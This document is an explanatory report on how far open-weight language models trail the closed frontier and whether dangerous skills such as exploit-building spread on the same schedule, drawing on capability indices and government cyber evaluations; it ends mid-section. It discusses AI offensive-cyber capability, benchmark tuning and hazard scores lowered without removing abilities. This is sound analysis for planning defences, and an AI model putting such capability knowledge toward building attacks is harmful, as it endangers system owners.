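# Does the spread of general chatbot capability mean the spread of dangerous AI capabilities?

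## What the question is and how a capability lag is measured

A capability lag is the time between the release of an AI model that performs at some level and the release of another developer's model that matches it. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers usually measure the lag between closed and open-weight ones. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached at a given date, and for several years closed models from a few American companies have been at the frontier. Followers are the companies, states or groups behind the frontier that either train their own models or download someone else's.

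Followers have caught up with one frontier model after another on general tests, at first after more than a year and lately within months. One could forecast from this record that if a closed model shows a dangerous capability today, followers will have it after the usual lag. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could contribute to mass harm, and safety testing concentrates on help with biological weapons, on cyberattack, and on the ability to act alone over long tasks. A developer can monitor how people use a closed model, block some requests, and withdraw the model, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. So if that forecast is right, the lag is roughly the time that governments and companies have to prepare.

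### From release dates to a lag

For a follower's model that comes out on date D with score S,

lag = D − T(S),

where T(S) is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this subtraction to every open-weight model that beat all the open-weight models before it.

The usual example of a capability lag is the time it took an open-weight model to match GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Meta released the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B 497 days later, on 23 July 2024. TIME reported this lag in 2024 as "about 16 months". On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale of general ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-4 scores about 126 and Llama 128.

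The formula gives a lag of only 71 days, however, if it uses Llama's own score of 128. GPT-4 never reached that score, so the closed model that Llama matched was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also finds a lag of 71 days, using a different index. The 16-month lag is the time open-weight models took to reach GPT-4's level, whereas the 71-day lag is the age of the closed capability that Llama equalled when it came out.

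The numbers differ so much because GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, scored only about two points higher. When scores rise that slowly, a tiny difference in score can change the measured lag by a year, and the scores are not that precise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121.5 to 134. The wait is the right measure for a warning about dangerous capabilities, because it starts when a closed model crosses the dangerous level. But analysts can compute a wait only after it has ended. For today's frontier, they have to look back from the best open-weight model and assume that future waits will resemble past ones.

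A gap in points is the frontier's score minus the best follower's score on the same day. In July 2024, Llama trailed the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by two points, which Epoch AI treated as a tie. Dividing the gap by the frontier's rate of progress gives the lag in months. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. A gap of eight points is therefore 16 months of progress at the slower pace and 7 months at the faster one. When the frontier speeds up, followers can fall further behind in points while their lag in months shrinks.

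### How the Epoch index combines tests

A single benchmark, or standard test of AI models, stays useful for only a short time. GPT-4 would have scored near zero on a benchmark hard enough to separate today's models, and every strong model now scores near 100% on most benchmarks from 2023. The ECI addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that took some of the same benchmarks as each of them.

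The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty B and a slope a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − B))),

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. The slope sets how sharply scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the expected score rises from 39% for a model at 140 to 59% for a model at 150. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72%. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, looking for the values that best reproduce the observed scores. The fit uses no information about release dates or computing power.

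Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These values are arbitrary, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, with length measured in human working time.

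The ECI's makers acknowledge that using a single number for general ability is a strong assumption. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an early version of the ECI to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On the benchmarks with the most data, it accounted for about four fifths of the variation in scores. The remaining variation had a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. The overall ranking seems solid, since in *Messier* (2026) a scale fitted to a separate collection of results put 74 models in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.84). But two models with the same ECI can have different strengths, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good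 in its own field.

### The lag since 2023

In mid-2023 the gap was large on any measure. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged scores on four benchmarks of that period and got 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 39.9 for Llama 2, then Meta's best open-weight model. In November 2024 Epoch AI put the lag at about one year. It now counts DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the first open-weight model to catch up with GPT-4, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. Claims of a one- to two-year lag fit this period.

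By October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), or seven points. Part of the drop from the earlier estimate of a year came from a change in method. Epoch AI now averaged over the whole range of scores, and it counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the difference was no longer statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, therefore counted as having caught up with GPT-4, which had 126. The new average ran from January 2023, so it included the long wait for an open-weight model to match GPT-4.

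The next estimate, in May 2026, put the lag at four months or eight points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This time, for each day from January to late May, the researchers took the best open-weight model and found the latest date when the closed frontier was still not significantly better. When they required the open-weight model's estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The six-month figure fits better with the eight-point gap, which equals nearly seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag has widened slightly since October, but the October estimate's interval already included four months and the procedure had changed, so the widening may not be real.

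Both the leading models and those behind them have improved since then. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, put the gap at five ECI points on 1 September in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and observed that it resets with every cycle of releases. The newest figures are Raschka's, from 3 December, and use an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

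Measuring the lag on the day an open-weight model is released understates how far behind open-weight models usually are, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better one appears. Kimi's had reached 93 days by 3 December. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate includes such days in its average, which is one reason it is higher.

Whether the lag is still shrinking depends on what one averages. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin extended the trend in lags on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on the date in the title. He did not believe this projection, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months for the whole period.

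### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the lag is calculated. yaroslavvb finds that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. The same formula gives about three and a half months with Epoch AI's October 2025 scores. The result also depends on which closed model is used for comparison, because closed models improve in jumps and a follower's score nearly always falls between two of them. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that counting from the closed model just above the follower makes the lag too short, while counting from the one just below makes it too long. The formula used for DeepSeek-V3 counts from the model above, so it tends to understate the lag. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind GPT-4o but 145 days behind Claude 3 Opus, which scored about one point less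 than Llama. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both groups, although this hides any sudden break in the trend.

The end date is also a choice. Kimi K3.1 Pro was on sale through Moonshot's service on 23 October, 12 days before anyone could download it. A developer has its own model before either date, which matters if the follower is a company or a state with access to that developer. The comparison also depends on the index. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. The two models are equal on the index Raschka used.

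A more serious problem is that developers can tune their models to the tests. Public benchmark questions can end up in training data, by accident or by design, while the makers of private benchmarks keep their questions to themselves. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model doing so. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and suggests that their developers work harder at raising public scores.

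The private figure of 8 to 10 months may be too high, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores, and because OpenAI had access to material from one of the private benchmarks. It is still probably the better guide for dangerous capabilities. Someone planning an attack faces problems that no developer has practised on, and a private test comes closer to that than a public one does. The lag also depends on the kind of task. Open-weight models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

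The formula can also understate the lag because T(S) is a release date, and closed developers do not always release their best models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. If a developer reached a score five months before it released anything at that level, the follower's true lag is five months longer than the formula gives. Followers may hold models back as well, but both Epoch AI and Raschka name unreleased closed models as a reason why the real distance could be greater. The error is most serious when a developer withholds a model because it has a dangerous ability. An open-weight model could then be the first released model with that ability, and the formula would give a lag of zero even if the withheld model had existed for a year. An estimate of how much warning there is would ideally count from the day the developer's own tests first detected the ability, but developers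 do not always publish that date.

### What the forecast takes for granted

Even a perfect measurement of the general lag would not be enough to predict when dangerous capabilities will spread. The prediction also requires dangerous skills to rise with general ability, as much in followers' models as in the leaders'. There are already signs that followers' dangerous skills can lag further behind than their general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured a longer lag for cyberattack than Epoch AI's four months for general ability. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 came close to the frontier on popular benchmarks but fell far short of it on a British cyber test. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, which are working code that uses a software flaw to attack a system, before releasing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi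 K3.1 Pro*).

Followers also have to continue to find the computing power and training methods that have kept them close so far. And a good test score has to reflect a capability that people can use in practice. That is least certain in biology, where much of the work depends on tacit know-how, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to convey in writing.

For a model's dangerous capabilities to lead to harm, someone also has to use them. Someone who downloads a large model needs machines to run it on, and usually tools and expertise to bring out what it can do. Safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs, must be absent or fail. Finally, someone must want to cause the harm and get past the intended victims' defences.

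If any of these conditions fails, the general lag is the wrong number to plan with. Most failures would delay the danger or prevent it. But a follower that trained a specialised model for one dangerous task could become capable of that task well before its general scores suggested it.

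## Whether dangerous skills rise together with general ability

One reason to expect dangerous skills to grow with general ability is that both depend on much of the same knowledge. A programmer who repairs a security flaw has to understand how the program fails, and an attacker needs the same understanding to exploit it. Knowing how viruses infect cells helps people make vaccines and could also help someone make a weapon. Developers want their models to be good at programming and biology because customers pay for both, so a follower could acquire dangerous abilities without aiming for them.

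### How closely scores move together

If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on most others, a general score helps predict skills it does not directly measure. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks by their rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

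Researchers often summarise such correlations with factor analysis, a family of methods for estimating how much of the variation in many scores a single underlying quantity could account for. In the simplest case, where every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, that share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If every pair of ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, a single factor can account for 73% of the variation in scores. The figure falls to 10% for ten unrelated benchmarks, because no factor can then account for more than one test's share of the variation.

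In most published estimates, a single general factor explains near 70% of the variation in language models' test scores. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found 66% across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% and allows for two smaller factors. For comparison, the general factor in human intelligence tests typically explains 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). One early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three substantial factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning, and the basic ability to predict the next piece of a text.

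In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used 12 ordinary benchmarks to calculate a general ability score for 26 chat models. They compared it with the models' results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. The rank correlation with general ability was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (The published figures are negative because the study scores hazardous knowledge as lower safety.) The computing power used to train a model correlated even more strongly with its biology result, at 0.911.

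These values are high. Pairs of ordinary benchmarks in the same study had an average correlation of 0.675, and Ren and colleagues cite 0.815 for the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests. Part of the difference is statistical, since a general score built from 12 tests is less noisy than any one of them. Still, as of 2024, models with higher general scores almost always scored higher on weapons knowledge too. However, WMDP tests knowledge, and a knowledge test is the kind of hazard test most likely to resemble a general exam. Its high correlation with general ability does not imply an equally high one for the ability to carry out an attack.

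### Why a high correlation can mislead about followers

All of these correlations depend on which models the researchers include. The chat models in *Safetywashing* ranged from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to Mixtral 8x22B, which is several hundred times larger. The small model does badly at nearly everything and the large one does much better, so any two tests will rank them in the same order. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. One of its sets of scores runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

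The policy question concerns a much narrower range of ability, because a leading follower is usually only a few months behind the frontier. Within that range, differences in particular skills can outweigh the difference in general ability. Height and weight are closely related in a group that includes toddlers and adults, but a two-centimetre difference in height is a poor guide to which of two adults is heavier.

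The general factor may have weakened among recent models. Krakauer divided models by release date and analysed four benchmarks separately in each period. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun training models to reason at length, it accounted for 64%. This would be a large drop, since the lowest possible share with four benchmarks is 25%, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish it. He also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. That figure may also rest on very few models, and correlations are harder to measure once most models score near the top of a test.

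Even if a general factor were strong and stable, we would still not know what causes it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and scores rise together because developers work on many skills at once to meet customer demand.

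The analysis offers a little evidence for the contingent world. One component accounted for about half of the variation, a lower share than in most of the studies above. A much smaller second component, only borderline significant, separated Claude models from the rest. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks that take many steps on a computer, and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's apparent priorities and suggests that its work on coding did not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics.

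In the deep world, a follower that catches up on general tests gets the dangerous skills as well. In the contingent world, it gets only the skills it trains for and others that closely resemble them. Developers would still have a reason to train for skills useful in cyberattack, because companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their own software. There is also a legitimate market for models that help with biological research, but hardly any for help with the steps that only a weapon-maker needs. So the contingent view would predict that followers lag briefly in hacking and perhaps longer in the more specialised parts of weapons work.

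### How developers pull skills apart

A developer can also weaken the link on purpose. For example, Moonshot chose to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's exploit-writing ability before releasing the weights. One general approach is unlearning, which is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that one unlearning method lowered models' WMDP scores while largely preserving their general capabilities. A developer could try for a similar result by leaving hazardous texts out of the training data. The correlations in *Safetywashing* therefore describe what happens when developers do not interfere much. A low hazard score after such interference may be misleading, because a method can lower the score on a particular test without removing the underlying ability.

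Training can also improve a dangerous skill. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2 from June. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company credited all of the improvement to post-training, the stage that follows a model's first large pass over text. The new model was good enough at finding and exploiting flaws that Z.ai delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tests by researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, later confirmed that the model could build complete exploits on its own (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). This is good evidence that a dangerous skill can improve within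 two months without a new base model, but weaker evidence that the skill was a by-product of general improvement, because post-training lets a developer choose what the model practises.

Much of that practice is trial and error on tasks that a computer can check. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that Chinese developers can keep up wherever someone can build a practice task that mirrors a popular benchmark, and that they have a commercial reason to do so because they want to appear close behind the leaders. He expects them to struggle more as the frontier moves into specialised work with less public data. He also considers their models strong and thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to tuning for tests. If he is right, followers' general scores will tend to somewhat overstate their abilities on unfamiliar tasks, and a dangerous skill will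 lag less the more closely it resembles the tasks that everyone practises.

Models with similar scores on a knowledge test can differ widely in hacking skill. In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. MMLU-Pro had become too easy to separate the models. DeepSeek's older R1 scored 87.5% on it but only 16.7% on Cybench.

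### The case of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) allows a more careful comparison because it estimates overall and cyber ability separately. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 and similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about six months overall but by only about four months in cyber ability.

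These estimates come from item response theory, a method from educational testing that the ECI also uses. CAISI's version estimates each task's difficulty but, unlike the ECI, has no separate slopes.

The individual scores are more informative than the two dates. The table compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners because of its skill at writing exploits. All figures are percentages from CAISI.

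| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in public software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
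| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench | Writing exploits for known browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 is close to the leaders on science questions and school mathematics, and far behind on the last three rows. It does at least as badly on PortBench, which tests a harmless skill, as on the dangerous skills, so these results don't suggest that followers fall short only on dangerous ones. CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps the tasks private, so developers cannot have practised on them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

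Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, give a fairer comparison than percentage scores because a few points near 100% can represent a large difference in ability. GPT-5.5's odds were about twice GLM-5.2's on GPQA Diamond, 2.5 times on ExploitBench, 3.7 times on the hacking puzzles and 5 times on PortBench. These ratios are rough because PortBench and ExploitBench give partial credit. The gaps on the dangerous tasks were wider than on GPQA Diamond but narrower than on PortBench, which tests ordinary software work that nobody could prepare for in advance.

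Cyber ability at the frontier also varies by task. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were nearly level on PortBench, but Mythos Preview was 16.5 points ahead at writing exploits and about 5 points behind on the hacking puzzles. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on a combined cyber index (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Jumps of this size make it hard to forecast a lag in cyber ability from past averages, whether or not general ability jumped at the same time.

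The two-month difference between GLM-5.2's overall and cyber lags probably doesn't mean much, since new frontier models appear every month or two and matching GLM-5.2 to a slightly different model would change either lag. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. But on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, UK AISI found it closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of seven months. So GLM-5.2's dangerous cyber skill lagged slightly less or slightly more than its general ability, depending on the test.

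Epoch AI's estimates don't give strong grounds for planning on a separate, longer delay for cyber capabilities. Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026 and the general lag at four months in May, but much of that difference comes from how it counted. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on the cyber index, just below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. Epoch AI counted back from October, but counting from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives a lag of about four months. The general estimate was also six months under the stricter of Epoch AI's two rules.

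The choice of benchmarks has affected the measured lag more than any of these factors. In an April 2026 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months overall and performed much like GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked comparable to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old, so about six months of the apparent lag depended on who chose the benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its list before it saw the results, and the list included PortBench, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

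DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 score within about two points of each other on every general benchmark that CAISI reports for both, including PortBench. On the hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 scores 39.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%. CAISI inferred DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks, so the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that the best open-weight model's hacking skill can improve while its general scores hardly change.

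### What these comparisons cannot show

CAISI fits its overall and cyber scales separately, so a score on one has no fixed relation to a score on the other. Epoch AI's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the researchers built a cyber index by adding 34 of them and scaling the result to rise at the same overall pace as general ability. Because of that scaling, the cyber index cannot show whether cyber skill has grown faster than general ability over the years. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that such an index can still reveal a sudden jump or a family of models that does unusually well in one field.

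Distances on these scales also depend partly on the statistical assumptions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in ability as one from 115 to 130. Lags in months are less affected by this problem, because matching a follower to an earlier model only requires the scale to put models in the right order.

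An average score can also hide whether a model has reached the level at which a skill becomes dangerous. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, clearly above GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average. A forecast based on the average score would have overstated how close Kimi K3 was to a working attack.

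CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives a figure for the model's lag in only one dangerous skill, cyber. The assessment also includes sensitive biology questions, but CAISI recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, and did not check whether the answers were correct.

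## Finding and exploiting software flaws

Breaking into a computer through a software flaw takes two skills, finding the flaw and building an exploit that takes advantage of it. The second is often harder because many flaws only crash a program, and a crash by itself gives an attacker no control over the machine.

Defenders can stop after the first step, because a company can repair a flaw without knowing whether anyone could exploit it. In early 2026, the best AI models suited defenders in this respect. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

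Exploits have also usually taken people a long time to build. According to Anthropic, building the exploit was the step that depended most on scarce expertise when attackers targeted known flaws. It cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. System owners could use that month to install patches. They would lose most of that time if anyone could download a model that builds exploits in hours, so the lag in exploit-building matters more for planning defences than the lag in finding flaws.

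### What CyberGym and ExploitBench measure

CyberGym tests models on 1,507 software flaws that developers have already repaired. The model receives a description of a flaw and has to write code that makes the program crash. A crash counts only if the same code doesn't crash the repaired version, which is meant to confirm that the model triggered the right flaw. CyberGym measures something between finding flaws and exploiting them, because the description tells the model what to look for and the task ends well before a working exploit. Axios, however, describes it as a test of how well models find known flaws. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to work from, which puts the highest practical score near 95%, and the strongest models are already close to it.

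ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, starts roughly where CyberGym stops. It uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give the model a version of V8 that still has one of these flaws, along with the official repair, and ask it to build an exploit. A program then checks which of 16 capabilities the exploit achieved. These range from reaching the flaw to full code execution, which earns all 16 points and means that the attacker can make V8 run any code they choose. In a browser, that would be like taking over one tab.

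The number of tasks on which a model achieves full code execution is a better measure of danger than its average score. A model that gets halfway on every task averages 8 out of 16, and so does a model that builds a complete exploit on half the tasks and scores zero on the rest, but the second model is far more useful to an attacker.

Neither benchmark tests whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a large program. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for this skill still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

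### The lag before Mythos Preview

In July 2026 UK AISI published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail in hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Part of it uses 70 short tasks, which cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, analysing programs without their source code, and cryptography. The institute sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would typically need:

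- technical non-expert (18 tasks), for someone with a technical background but little experience of cybersecurity;
- apprentice (25 tasks), for someone with one to three years of experience;
- practitioner (19 tasks), for someone with three to ten years;
- expert (8 tasks), for someone with more than ten years.

Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In the institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

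The lag probably shrank, but it is hard to say by how much because the institute gives only a range for 2025 and the 2026 figures are based on two models. The 2026 figures do not seem to depend on how long the models were allowed to work. When UK AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 of its tasks and 20 times the budget, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

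The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6 at its developer's listed price. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

Of the 70 tasks, 43 are at the two easiest levels and only eight are at the expert level, so the results are stronger evidence about routine hacking skill than about the rare skill of building exploits for well-protected software. UK AISI also warned that the results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps in frontier capability, made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

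### The jump in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company's selected partners used the model through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 tasks. No other model that Cheng and colleagues compared under the same conditions achieved it on any task. The benchmark's public results included one other model that did, on two tasks, using proprietary supporting tools. In one case, Mythos Preview succeeded with an approach that one of the benchmark's creators had privately discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

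A second benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws from a wider range of software and gives no partial credit. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws within two hours, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60 to 70% of the flaws permit full code execution, so Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly a quarter of the feasible ones.

Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models on both benchmarks. ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts for their own test. Epoch AI then compared Mythos Preview with other models on its cyber index, which in June combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit-building. That comparison put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen no advantage over GPT-5.5. Some published scores came from an early internal version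 of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the benchmarks were too easy to show the difference between GPT-5.5 and the version that partners received.

If past trends had held, defenders would have had until about March 2027 before open-weight models reached Mythos Preview's level. Closed models would have reached that level seven months after April 2026, and open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. Epoch AI's interval for that seven-month jump is 3 to 13 months, so the date could fall anywhere from November 2026 to September 2027. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models at this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027.

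### Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August

At first, open-weight models seemed to be acquiring this capability slowly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with the weights to follow by 27 July, and it never achieved full code execution in the joint British and American assessment. The Decoder noted that GLM-5.2 had not achieved it either. Kimi K3's average score was higher, at 32% against 24%, so open-weight models were getting further with each release but still falling short of full code execution.

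Kimi K3's zero successes in 41 tasks rule out a success rate close to the leaders' rate of about one in two, but they don't prove that it lacks the ability. A model with a 7% chance of success on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after Kimi K3, and released the weights two weeks later. It published the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai reported an average ExploitBench score of about 8.70 out of 16. Kimi K3 scored 32%, or about 5.1 out of 16.

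In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic likened it to Mythos Preview and wrote that the spread they had expected since April had happened. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, summarised the finding as near parity.

Anthropic is a competitor that has kept its own model of this kind restricted, so it stands to gain if people see GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But a company rarely benefits from announcing that a rival has almost caught up with its best-known model. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body with no model to sell, provides the most useful check.

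### The Japanese test

The Japanese institute reported on 2 October that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based that conclusion on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about a month by then. The institute tested the newer model in the same way and published the results on 30 October, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

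In the first run GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 out of 16, much worse than its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which averaged 2.80. The researchers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They repeated the test after changing three settings in the software that passes tasks and results to the model. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34, while GLM-5.2 rose only to 3.37. Because the researchers changed all three settings at once, they could not tell how much each one had contributed.

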